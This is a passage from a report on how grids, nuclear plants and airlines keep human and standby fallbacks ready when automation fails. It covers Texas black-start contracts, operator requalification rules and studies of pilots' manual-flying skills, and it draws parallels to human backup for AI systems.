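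ERCOT considers more than price when it chooses plants. A computer program searches for combinations of plants that could restore the whole grid, and staff make the final choice. They consider how much power each plant could supply, how quickly it starts, and how close it is to cities and nuclear power stations, which need outside electricity for their safety systems.

The main conditions are:

- The plant must be able to start in less than six hours.
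- It must have enough backup fuel on site to run at full output for 72 hours. ERCOT can waive this if it would otherwise have too few plants.
- Qualified staff must be on duty around the clock or able to reach the plant within an hour of a blackout.
- Its owner must show, physically or in a simulation, that the plant can start the largest motor at the next power station.
- After winning a contract, the plant must pass a test every quarter. ERCOT can also test it without warning.

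The basic test required of US plants checks that a unit can start without outside power and energise a dead section of its own switchgear. FERC and NERC recommended also testing, where feasible, whether the unit can energise the line and start the next station, because a unit that starts perfectly may still be unable to do its job in the restoration plan.

A tougher contract can also reduce the number of bidders. ERCOT told FERC and NERC that the number of plants applying to provide black start had fallen. Some owners blamed the extra compliance work, and others complained about the bidding process, which required staff to sign papers by hand and scan them. ERCOT had still bought enough capacity according to its own simulations, but these assumed that gas would keep flowing to the plants throughout the blackout.

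Great Britain's standard instead sets deadlines for restoring power, requiring 60% of regional demand to be back within 24 hours and all demand within five days. The government gave the national system operator until 31 December 2026 to be able to meet them. In Texas, ERCOT's terms for bidders are detailed, but the aim is only to restore each area "within a reasonable amount of time". A fixed target lets planners work out how many plants they need and lets outsiders see when a restoration has fallen short. But Britain can't test its target without a blackout, so it also has to rely on models to judge whether it would succeed.

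### The Texas freeze of February 2021

Early on 15 February 2021, extreme cold shut down power stations across Texas, and ERCOT cut off millions of customers to keep the rest of the grid running. ERCOT later said the grid had come within minutes of total collapse. In *Texans pay millions for units that can restart power grid*, the American-Statesman compared black-start contracts, obtained under public records law, with power station outage records. Black-start units at six of the 13 plants under contract had failed at some point during the freeze.

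One of them, a gas unit near Houston, was down when the grid nearly collapsed. Another Houston-area unit was out for nearly two and a half days. The city of Denton's whole power station was down for 48 hours, first because its gas supply stopped and then because equipment froze.

The count of six probably overstates the danger, because the failures did not all happen at the same time and some plants had other units that could have been used instead. Austin Energy's failed unit was a backup that was out for about 13 hours, and the company said any of the four turbines at the site could be used. ERCOT and the plant owners pointed out that many black-start units had stayed available.

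Even so, chance alone can't explain the failures. Suppose that each of the 13 plants had a 5% chance of failing in any given week, independently of the others. Six or more would then fail in the same week about once in a thousand years. The plants failed together because the same cold hit all of them, and that cold had also brought the grid close to a blackout. A unit that works 95% of the time is much less useful if the other 5% falls in the weeks when the grid is most likely to fail.

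None of the owners lost any pay. The contracts penalized failed tests but made broad exceptions for natural disasters, and ERCOT never ordered a black start. ERCOT had also chosen the plants for the next two years shortly before the storm, so it could not consider how they performed during it.

The same thing happened on a larger scale during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. More than 150 black-start units in the eastern US, with a combined capacity of about 19,000 MW, had outages. About three-quarters of them ran on gas.

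### Fuel that needs the grid

A blackout in Texas could cut off the fuel needed to end it. Most of the state's black-start units burn gas, but its gas production and processing plants mostly run on electricity from the grid, and only some have backup generators. Texas rules on gas shortages make this worse because they put households ahead of all power stations, including the ones that would restart the grid. FERC and NERC recommended that regulators consider giving black-start plants higher priority, since that would also bring electricity back to households sooner.

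Plants can guard against losing gas by storing a second fuel, usually oil, on site. ERCOT required 72 hours of backup fuel for contracts starting in 2024. But some units have to start on gas before they can switch to oil, and others need outside electricity to start on oil, so neither kind could use its stored oil in a total blackout with no gas. One plant owner told FERC and NERC that oil deliveries took 7 to 20 days, so a unit with three days' worth of oil might run out long before the next delivery. Another owner had no say in how much oil its plant kept, because a different company bought the fuel and decided when the plant ran.

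NERC found similar gaps in the rest of the country. About half of the black-start units it surveyed could use a second fuel, but only a few had ever tested starting on it. Of the 79 companies that answered a question about fuel contracts, 42% had no guaranteed supply or delivery. Only three of the 11 regional coordinators set a minimum for backup fuel, and those minimums ranged from 12 to 16 hours of running time.

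Several companies told NERC that gas would probably keep flowing in the early stages of a blackout. One pipeline company said that 97% of the compressor stations on its main lines run on gas and have backup power, and homes without electricity would use less gas. But NERC found no study that tested this assumption, and most plant owners had not checked whether their oil suppliers could deliver during a blackout.

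Restoration plans also have to set the order in which customers get electricity. After the 2021 storm, one Texas transmission company's list of facilities that had declared themselves priorities grew from about 200 to more than 2,000. Operators can't serve that many in the first few hours, so some companies now rank the facilities themselves and put gas facilities near the cranking paths at the top.

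### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The largest recent test of black start in Europe began at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years. A panel of 49 experts found no single cause in its final report, published in March 2026. Voltage rose quickly in Spain, generators disconnected to avoid damage, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher.

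The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal developed too fast for anyone to intervene. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing on its report, three groups of generators in south-west Spain disconnected within 20 seconds, removing about 2,000 MW. Four seconds later, the peninsula had lost its remaining alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. Spanish operators could lower the voltage with equipment called shunt reactors, but they had to switch it by hand. Only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and the manual procedure was too slow for them to add the rest. Automatic systems cut off customers, but that is a remedy for a shortage of power, and the problem was high voltage. This fits Bainbridge's rule that failures which develop in seconds need an automatic response.

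People could manage the restoration, which took hours rather than seconds. Operators used hydroelectric plants and the links to France and Morocco, according to the EU energy regulator, ACER (*Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*). By 15:30, Spain had eight black-start islands running, according to Power Peak Digest. Some first attempts to start units failed, and certain lines kept disconnecting. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22, just under 12 hours after the blackout, and Spain's at 04:00, after about 15 and a half hours. Power returned to customers slightly later. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported restoring 99.95% of demand by 07:00.

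Spain and Portugal recovered much better than Texas expects to, partly because the blackout stopped at the French border and the working grid next door could supply power. The north-eastern US recovered from its 2003 blackout in the same way, and Austin Energy notes that the region did not need to carry out its black-start plans. Texas has few connections to its neighbours, so it would have to rely much more on its own generating units. It was also a mild spring day in Spain, and a restart during a Texas freeze would be harder.

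Even in these conditions, some of the units did not work. The panel listed black-start capability, testing and communication among the areas for improvement. According to Digital Substation, it called for tests at least every three years and after major changes to a plant's voltage controls or protection systems. Texas already tests its plants four times a year, but that didn't prevent the failures in 2021, because a test in mild weather can't show whether a plant will start in a freeze.

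### What does it cost?

The contracts in force during the 2021 freeze paid 13 Texas plants a total of $13.7 million over two years. That is $6.85 million a year, or about $60 per plant per hour, roughly what it costs to employ one skilled operator. Individual contracts ranged from $650,000 for a rural cooperative's plant to more than $1.5 million for the unit near Houston.

ERCOT passes the cost on to all consumers. Its grid delivered about 390 million megawatt-hours in 2021, so the service cost about 1.8 cents per megawatt-hour. A Texas household that uses 14 megawatt-hours a year would have paid about 25 cents towards it, or 0.015% of an annual bill of about $1,700.

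Other grids pay more. PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people between Chicago and the Atlantic coast, spends roughly $70 million a year, or about 9 cents per megawatt-hour, five times the Texas figure. PJM's payments can include the cost of building black-start equipment as well as a fee for standing by. The same household would pay about $1.25 a year for the service, still less than 0.1% of its bill.

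These figures leave out several costs, such as the time transmission companies spend on planning and training. The Texas figure also predates the 72-hour fuel rule, so the current cost is probably higher. The service would be easy to justify even at several times the price. Texas produces roughly $5 billion in goods and services a day. If black-start units shortened a total blackout by one day, and all output would otherwise have been lost that day, $6.85 million a year would be worth paying even if such a blackout happened only once in 700 years. Some output could be made up later, but the estimate also leaves out deaths and property damage.

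The low price also helps explain why the service was weak. Alison Silverstein, a former adviser to FERC and the Texas utility regulator, told the American-Statesman that ERCOT should offer longer contracts and more money, and in return require backup fuel, protection against the cold and penalties for outages.

### A standby contract for human labour

A government or a large firm could buy human fallback for AI in much the same way. For example, it could pay an hourly price for a team of trained claims clerks and specify how many claims they must be able to handle, how soon they must start and how long they must be able to continue. It could then test them without warning.

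Keeping claims clerks on standby would cost far more than black start. A power station already earns money by selling electricity, so its standby fee only has to cover the extra cost of staying ready. Clerks whose work has gone to an AI system have no such income, so the buyer would have to pay their full wages or give them a share of the everyday claims, which would also keep them in practice.

The buyer would also have to check whether the backup depends on anything that would fail with the main system, as a gas-fired generator does when its gas supply needs grid power. Clerks who find files with an AI search tool may be unable to work when the AI supplier fails. A second AI supplier is a poor backup if its model runs in the same data centre as the first. A drill that switches off only the main system would miss these dependencies, just as starting a generator on gas doesn't show whether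 it will start on oil. A useful test removes everything that would be lost in the real event.

Payment should depend on the same event. Under the Texas contracts, a plant could be unavailable when the grid was minutes from collapse and still receive its full fee. A standby team that passes every scheduled drill but can't work when the AI goes down should lose some of its pay.

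## How do nuclear plants keep their operators able to take control?

Federal law requires US nuclear plants to keep their operators ready to take control. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses everyone who works a power reactor's controls and sets a minimum number of control-room shifts for each of them. They must also complete a recurring programme of training and tests, called requalification, for as long as they hold the licence.

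A large reactor needs skilled operators partly because shutting it down does not make it safe right away. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, equal to about 6% of full power just after shutdown, 1% an hour later and 0.5% after a day. For a reactor that makes 3,000 MW of heat at full power, that is about 180 MW at first and 15 MW a day later. If nothing carries that heat away, the fuel melts. Automatic systems act first, and operators then have to work out what has failed and keep the fuel cool for hours or days.

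### What Three Mile Island changed

Many of the present rules go back to an accident in which operators took over from the automation and made things worse. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so for more than two hours the operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping through it. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators saw the water level rising in one tank, the pressuriser, concluded that the reactor had too much water, and cut the pumps back. About half the core melted, though it would probably have survived if they had left the pumps alone.

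A presidential commission under John Kemeny found that operators at Three Mile Island had received too little training for serious accidents. Their simulator could not reproduce what they saw on the morning of the accident, when the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell. Applicants for an operator's licence could also fail the emergency section of the NRC's examination and still pass on their average mark.

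Before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, operators already had to requalify, but many of them practised on simulators built to resemble a different plant. In 1982 Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write rules on simulator training and requalification tests. The NRC rewrote its operator rules in 1987 as Part 55 of its regulations, and the current text is online in eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (1987).

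### Earning the licence and keeping it

An applicant takes a written examination that samples from 14 subjects, from reactor theory to radiation safety. The examination for senior operators, who direct the others, adds seven more, including how to choose the right procedure in an emergency. In the operating test, the applicant walks through the plant with an examiner and handles normal and emergency situations, usually on a simulator. Before applying, trainees must have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity (the state of its chain reaction) at the controls of the plant or its simulator. Someone who fails can apply again after two months, then after six months, and after that only every two years.

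An operator's licence lasts six years, covers one facility and ends if the operator leaves the company. The NRC can waive the examinations for someone with recent experience at a comparable plant, but that person must still learn the new plant's procedures and apply for a licence there. A plant therefore can't borrow a crew from another company in an emergency, and has to keep its own reserve operators.

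To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, about a ninth of a full-time job. A shift counts only if it is in a post that the plant must fill with a licensed person, so a manager can't stay active by watching others work. Anyone who falls short must spend at least 40 hours on shift under a licensed operator, including a full tour of the plant and all the shift handovers, before taking the controls again. Forty hours is too short to relearn the job, but it is enough to catch up on the plant's current state, which Bainbridge's operators used to do by arriving early.

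Each requalification programme lasts at most 24 months, and the next one must follow promptly. Operators have to pass an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each programme. Part 55 also lists 27 manoeuvres and faults to practise. Twelve come round every year, including:

- starting the reactor up and shutting it down
- controlling the feedwater by hand
- changing power by 10% or more with the control rods in manual
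- dealing with a leak of coolant or a loss of electrical power.

Operators practice the other fifteen every two years, including a dropped control rod, a broken steam line, and the malfunction of an automatic system that affects reactivity. The last of these trains them to switch to manual control.

A plant can depart from this list if the NRC approves a programme based on a "systems approach to training". The plant analyses the job, sets training objectives from that analysis, trains and tests people against them, and revises the training according to how they perform at work. Its operators must still pass the yearly test and the written examination.

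### A simulator for each plant

Operators practice taking control mostly on simulators, because real emergencies have become too rare to learn from. In the early 1980s, a typical US reactor shut down unexpectedly several times a year. If a reactor now does so once every two years and an operator is on duty for a fifth of all hours, that operator will be at the controls for an unexpected shutdown about once every ten years.

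Crews usually train on a plant-referenced simulator, which copies the control room of one plant and lets them follow that plant's procedures. If applicants use it to gain their required experience at the controls, it must model the fuel most recently loaded into the reactor, because a reactor behaves differently after each refuelling. The owner must test the simulator throughout its life, keep the results for four years and correct any differences from the plant. If a problem found in testing is still uncorrected when operators take their examinations, the owner must make the test result available to the NRC. The NRC published a draft update of its guide to these simulators in April 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

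A faithful simulator would have helped the Three Mile Island crew, but only if its designers had thought of a stuck valve. Part 55 only requires a simulator to reproduce the accidents "to which the simulator has been designed to respond", so Bainbridge's warning about faults nobody has imagined still applies.

### Controls that work without the software

Operators can take over from failed automation only if their own controls still work. On 25 February 1983 the protection system at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey signalled the reactor to shut down. Two circuit breakers should have opened and cut the power that held up the control rods, but both stuck. An operator pressed the manual trip button about 30 seconds later and the rods dropped. The button worked because it also energised a second coil in each breaker, which the automatic signal did not use. The breakers had failed in the same way three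 days earlier, but nobody noticed because an operator had pressed the button at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

Digital protection systems make such shared failures harder to rule out. A plant typically has four channels that measure the same conditions, and the reactor trips if any two of them signal a trip. The system therefore fails only if at least three channels fail. If each one fails independently once in 1,000 demands, that happens about four times in a billion demands (4 × 0.001³). But all four may run the same software. If only 1% of channel failures come from a software fault that disables every channel at once, the system fails once in 100,000 demands, which is 2,500 times as often. Adding channels with the same software would not help, just as the backup computer at NATS did not help when it received the same flight plan. A separate manual control that works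 nine times out of ten would cut the failures to one in a million demands.

In 1993 the NRC's commissioners adopted a policy on common-cause software failure, in which one fault disables several channels at once. Plants with digital protection must have displays and controls in the main control room that are independent of the protection computers and of a different type. Operators must be able to use them to start the critical safety functions, such as stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core and sealing the containment building. A 2023 revision kept the manual controls as the normal requirement, but applicants may now propose another approach if the design is comparably safe, and may use risk analysis to argue that a particular failure needs less backup.

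The newest large US reactors, the two AP1000 units at Vogtle in Georgia, have manual switches wired directly to the safety equipment, bypassing the protection computers. IEEE 603, an engineering standard for reactor safety systems, also calls for manual controls. NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed October 2026 as the planned date for adopting the standard's 2018 edition.

Manual controls depend on the skill of the person using them. When the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main feedwater on 9 June 1985, an operator tried to start the emergency supply by hand and pressed the wrong two buttons, which cut off water to both steam generators. Colleagues ran to the equipment and restored the flow within about 15 minutes, largely by working valves and pumps by hand.

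### Do the tests show that operators are ready?

Roughly nine in ten applicants pass the initial examination, and most crews pass the yearly test. These pass rates are weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because plants withdraw weak candidates before the examination and usually write the questions themselves. *Proposed Rule* (Callan, 1997), a paper from the NRC's top staff official to its commissioners, proposed that plants prepare the whole initial examination and grade the written part. The NRC would still be able to write examinations, both in case it lost confidence in a plant's tests and to keep its own staff proficient at writing them. The final rule of 1999 made the change optional for plants and kept the NRC's right to approve every examination.

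Plants may write questions that are too easy, which is partly why NRC examiners had many of the early plant-written drafts revised. In requalification examinations, operators are also allowed to consult the plant's manuals, and a question whose answer they can simply look up tests little beyond their ability to find information. NRC standards direct examiners to reject such questions.

Inspectors also look at failure rates, and generally suspect a weak programme when more than 20% of crews fail. Because each plant has so few crews, this catches only some of the weak programmes. Suppose a plant has six crews and each has a 20% chance of failing. The plant exceeds the limit only if at least two crews fail, so its chance of staying within the limit in a given year is 0.8⁶ + 6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵, or about 66%.

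Researchers at the Halden laboratory in Norway tested fourteen licensed European crews on a simulated burst tube in a steam generator. The crews faced a standard version first, then a harder one in which a broken steam line and missing radiation readings hid the usual signs. One crew missed the researchers' time limit for isolating the leak in the standard version, and seven missed it in the harder one. The crews were using an unfamiliar control-room layout, so they might have done better in their own control rooms. But the result suggests that passing familiar drills is weak evidence of how well a crew will cope with a disguised fault.

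Minimum staffing requirements for each shift also do not guarantee that anyone is paying attention. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

### What does it cost?

US plants commonly divide their operators into five or six crews and keep one crew in training at any time, so operators spend up to a fifth of their working time staying qualified. The plant also employs instructors and maintains the simulator. Paperwork adds a little more work. The NRC estimates that reporting and record-keeping under Part 55 takes 171,299 hours a year across 94 organisations, an average of about 1,800 hours each, or one full-time job. Some of those organisations run small research reactors, so a power plant's figure is probably higher.

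Training operators adds about 2% to the cost of producing a plant's electricity, according to a rough calculation with assumed prices. The calculation assumes that five licensed operators are in training at any time, that 15 people teach them and run the simulator, and that each of the 20 costs $200,000 a year. A $15 million simulator that lasts 15 years adds $1 million a year, bringing the total to $5 million. A 1,000 MW plant that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so the training costs about 63 cents per megawatt-hour. US nuclear electricity costs roughly $30 per megawatt-hour to produce.

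Large reactors can afford such training because a few operators control so much output. Several companies now want to build small reactors. For a 5 MW reactor, the same training bill would come to about $127 per megawatt-hour, four times the total production cost at a large plant.

### New rules for reactors that need less help

In spring 2026 the NRC introduced a second set of operator rules, for plants that apply under a new licensing route called Part 53. The agency unveiled the rule on 25 March (NEI Magazine, 2026), and it took effect on 29 April (NRC, 2026). Part 53 is open to any type of reactor, whereas the older rules were written mainly for water-cooled ones, as the NRC noted when it proposed the change. Several manoeuvres listed in the older rules, such as adding boron to the cooling water, make no sense in a reactor cooled by gas or molten salt.

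Part 53 gives plants more freedom to design their own programmes, as eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program* sets out:

| | Part 55 | Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts to stay active | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | As set in the plant's own proficiency programme |
| After a lapse | 40 supervised hours on shift | Steps in the plant's own programme |
| Testing | Operating test every year, written examination in each programme of up to 24 months | One complete examination at least every 24 months |
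| Practice | 27 listed items, or a programme based on job analysis | A programme based on job analysis |
| After a failed requalification test | The NRC may require more training before return | Off licensed duties until retrained and retested |

Under Part 53, the NRC still has to approve each programme and may send someone to watch the examinations, and simulators still have to match the latest fuel load. Part 53 is stricter than the older rule on failed tests. Its largest loosening is that operators may now go two years between tests at the controls.

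The NRC's draft guidance, *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, covers the familiar operators and senior operators, along with a third kind, generally licensed reactor operators. This third kind would work at plants designed so that no human action is needed to limit an accident. They would hold their licences under the rule itself, without applying individually to the NRC. An early NRC draft proposed "certified operators" whom the agency would not license at all.

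A third route, Part 57, would go further for microreactors, the smallest designs. The NRC published the proposal on 1 May 2026 as *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects it to cut licensing to 6 to 12 months and notes that it supports autonomous operation. The blogger genathekernel, in *NRC Part 57* (2026), interprets the proposal to mean that one licensed operator could in theory run a whole fleet of microreactors remotely, with nobody on site.

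### Should the rules loosen?

The best argument for loosening the operator rules at small plants is that their reactors give off little heat after shutdown. A microreactor that makes 15 MW of heat gives off only about 0.9 MW just after shutdown, and some designs can lose that much through the reactor's walls without pumps. Unlike a large reactor, such a plant can cool safely on its own, so training its crew for emergency cooling would add cost but little safety. Requiring fewer manual actions also gives operators fewer chances to repeat the mistake made at Three Mile Island. An NRC draft analysis reported by Utility Dive estimates that Part 53 as a whole would save each applicant $53.6 million to $68.2 million, though only part of that would come from the operator rules.

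This argument relies on the designers' safety analysis, and most of these designs have little or no commercial operating record to check it against. Three Mile Island's designers had also analysed possible accidents before its partial meltdown in 1979. Operators at a plant that almost never needs them also get little practice, which is the irony Bainbridge described. A plant could make up for this with more simulator time, but Part 53 leaves the amount to the plant, subject to NRC approval.

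A safe shutdown protects the public, but customers still lose their electricity. If a software fault forced a fleet of 50 autonomous microreactors to shut down, one remote operator could not run them all by hand. Losing their combined 250 MW would have little effect on a national grid, but a mine or military base with no other supply would lose all its power. Rules for nuclear operators have always aimed to prevent accidents, so a plant that meets them fully may still have no fallback for its output.

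The case for loosening the rules is weaker at existing large plants, which give off as much heat after shutdown as ever. The NRC is revising Part 55 for them too, as part of the regulatory overhaul that President Trump ordered in May 2025. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists Part 55 among the rules affected, and the NRC announced the proposal in September 2026. It aims in part to make licensing control-room staff more flexible, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale 2026). Changes the NRC listed earlier would have let applicants substitute something else for the plant walkthrough while the plant was under construction, and let plants request examination waivers for operators at sites with several units of the same design. The NRC also sensibly asked how people who pass before their plant opens would keep their knowledge until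 requalification begins.

The NRC can make some changes to operator licensing without a new rule. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026) reports that the agency has merged its separate test of basic reactor theory into each plant's written examination, and now bases its grading of mistakes in the operating test more closely on how much they matter for safety.

The NRC has left itself little time to consider objections to the Part 55 proposal. PRIA's *NRC Lists Safe Minor Changes to Nuclear Plant Operating Licenses* (2026) gives 9 November 2026 as the comment deadline, and the president's order requires final rules within 18 months, by 23 November.

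Flexible rules also demand more of the regulator. An inspector can check from a timesheet whether an operator worked seven shifts last quarter, but has to know the job to judge whether a plant's own proficiency programme works. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell says that the NRC has lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and will replace them with interns and fellows. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that the commissioners have also approved changes that cut resources for safety inspections at large plants by about 38%.

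## How does aviation keep pilots able to fly without automation?

Airline pilots may have to take over from automation within seconds. US rules require them to have made recent take-offs and landings, pass regular simulator checks and train in a set of hand-flown manoeuvres. Regulators recommend, but do not require, that pilots also fly by hand on ordinary flights, and each airline decides how much to allow.

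On most flights the autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets the engine power, and the flight management computer follows a route the pilots entered before departure. A pilot flying by hand usually still has the flight director, which shows on the instrument display which way to steer. Pilots call flying without any of these systems "raw data" flying.

### What the rules require

A US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. Anyone who falls short has to make three under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure, before flying passengers again. Captains also take a proficiency check every year, with a second check or a simulator course about six months later. For first officers, these intervals are twice as long.

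These rules set no minimum time at the controls. A pilot who flies by hand for five minutes per flight could meet the 90-day rule with 15 minutes of hand flying. Nuclear operators must work at least 56 hours on shift each quarter, though they also spend much of that time watching automatic systems.

The FAA toughened simulator training after a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the Colgan captain pulled it up. FlightGlobal reported in 2017 that pilots used to practise powering out of an approaching stall while losing as little height as possible. They now practise full stalls, and learn to lower the nose first and accept some loss of height.

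In FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert to airlines, the agency listed the hand-flown exercises it had added to required training:

- slow flight
- loss of reliable airspeed readings
- instrument departures and arrivals
- recovery from upsets, such as an extreme bank
- preventing and recovering from stalls
- recovery from a bounced landing.

Airlines had until March 2019 to introduce most of these exercises. Older rules already required pilots to handle an engine failure during take-off and on approach. But pilots know many of the exercises in advance. The FAA acknowledges in *Flightpath Management* (2022), its main guidance on the subject, that repetitive drills may not reveal a pilot's real skill. It suggests less familiar tests, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out with no flight director, no autothrottle and no help from controllers.

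### What regulators only recommend

In January 2013 the FAA sent airlines a safety alert, SAFO 13002, encouraging them to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, issued a similar bulletin that April. The FAA's 2017 alert, SAFO 17007, went further, recommending that pilots sometimes hand-fly the entire departure and arrival, and possibly the whole flight. The captain would decide each time based on the weather, traffic and the crew's fatigue. The alert also advised airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supported the number.

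The advice on quotas came from ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training. In *Recommendation 16-9*, adopted in 2016, the committee's working group said it was "not aware of any current evidence to support a specific target" and wanted the FAA to revisit the question if such evidence appeared.

The FAA repeated the advice, including the warning about quotas, in its 2022 guidance, Advisory Circular 120-123. It added that airlines should make sure the extra pilots on long flights, who may seldom land the aircraft, also get time at the controls. The circular has no legal force, but King's *Hands on* was still urging pilots of jets and turboprops to follow it in May 2026.

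Europe's regulator, EASA, is more cautious than the FAA about hand flying on normal flights. It revised its bulletin on 23 June 2025, and *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (EASA, 2025) notes that the FAA's circular allows for extensive hand flying on such flights. EASA wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise, and to use flight data to check whether hand flying leads to larger deviations. It judged that the problem did not justify a binding directive. European airlines' policies still range from requiring full automation except during take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height.

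### How much do pilots fly by hand?

*Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a notice from the Pan-American aviation safety group RASG-PA, cites flight data from three large airlines showing an average of less than five minutes of hand flying per flight. If five minutes is typical everywhere, a short-haul pilot who makes 400 flights a year and handles half of them gets about 17 hours of hand flying a year. A long-haul pilot who makes 78 eight-hour flights a year and handles a third of them gets a little over two hours, out of more than 600 hours in the air.

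The same notice describes an experiment in which Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a raw-data approach in a simulator. Short-haul pilots stayed closer to the correct path than long-haul pilots. Beyond 2,000 or 3,000 flight hours, total experience seemed to matter less than daily practice and the time since flight school. The two groups also flew different aircraft, which may explain part of the gap.

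IATA, the airlines' trade association, surveyed pilots for its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020), which is based on 5,650 responses. Of the pilots who answered a question about their airline's policy, 36% said it allowed and supported hand flying without limits. The share was 57% in Europe and 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. About three in ten said their airline's policy was to engage the autopilot as soon as possible after take-off and disengage it as late as possible before landing. More than half of those who answered another question said they never flew an approach with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off.

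Some pilots also avoid hand flying where the rules allow it. Airlines routinely check flight data for deviations, and several pilots told IATA that managers used the data to punish people. Leaving the autopilot on avoids the risk of a call from the safety department about flying slightly too fast. The IATA survey was not representative because only 4% of respondents worked in North America and pilots who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer. But Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) also reported, from a survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over twenty airlines, that fear of monitoring discourages practice and that some airlines ban hand flying on passenger flights.

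### Hand skills and thinking skills

Manual flying requires moving the controls accurately and knowing where the aircraft is, what comes next and whether the instruments are right. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested these skills separately. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. A second pilot, who worked for the researchers, carried out instructions but gave no advice.

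The pilots had lost little of their manual flying skill. On the arrival, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with the autopilot on, and 15% when flying on raw data. They missed 2% of their assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet with the autopilot on, and 10% on raw data. Neither difference was statistically significant, although only two of the 16 pilots ever practised on normal flights with all the automation off.

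Thinking skills held up much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate with charts and ground radio beacons. The researchers later introduced instrument faults and disabled the system that normally warns pilots of them.

| Situation | What went wrong | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating by charts and beacons | At least one significant error | 15 of 16 |
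| Same | Descended below the minimum altitude on the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Same | Flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |
| Faulty altimeter | Followed it away from the assigned altitude | 12 of 16 |
| Faulty heading indicator | Followed it off course | 6 of 16 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | Slowed until the stall warning went off | 15 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots could still tune a beacon and fly to it. Their mistakes came later, when they lost track of their position or of the next step on the chart. They noticed almost every instrument fault, but several never compared the bad instrument with the good one on the other side of the cockpit. When the first stall warning sounded, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added power. Half the pilots went on to set off the warning between four and 13 times.

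Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar faults. Under the FAA's approach, a simulator session on loss of airspeed may therefore prepare pilots for little beyond that session.

Pilots' attention while the automation was flying seemed to matter. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and pilots who are weak at navigation may also daydream more. Casner and colleagues think pilots might keep their skills by closely following what the computer does, but doubt that people can do this for hours with a system that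 seldom fails. Their doubt fits the vigilance experiments Bainbridge described.

Pilots did worse in an earlier test of basic handling. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that 30 airline pilots flew five instrument manoeuvres without automation and fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate on all five. Both findings can be right, because Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, and their pilots were rusty but safe. Those pilots had all practised raw-data flying thoroughly at the start of their careers, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold for pilots who learn less of it.

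### Pilots who stopped flying

The FAA also paid for a study of pilots who had been away from flying altogether. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), by a team at Honeywell, which makes cockpit systems, compared three groups of eight pilots: those who were current, those who had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and those who had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier. Half flew the Airbus A320 and half the Boeing 737. Each pilot flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles in seven stages and explained their decisions along the way.

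Knowledge of the automation faded most. Pilots who had been away could often say what information they wanted but not which page of the flight computer held it, and those away longest were more likely to engage the autopilot in the wrong mode. The pilots kept their understanding of how the aircraft flies and their local knowledge of the two airports, and every pilot landed from a stable approach. One who had been away for more than a year said he "had the comfort and confidence but not the performance".

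Eleven of the pilots who had been away returned for a second test five months later. Ten landed normally, and one had to abandon the approach after setting the flaps too late. Four lost track of their descent while doing other tasks and had to correct their descent. This test probably understates the decline, because the pilots had flown much the same trip before.

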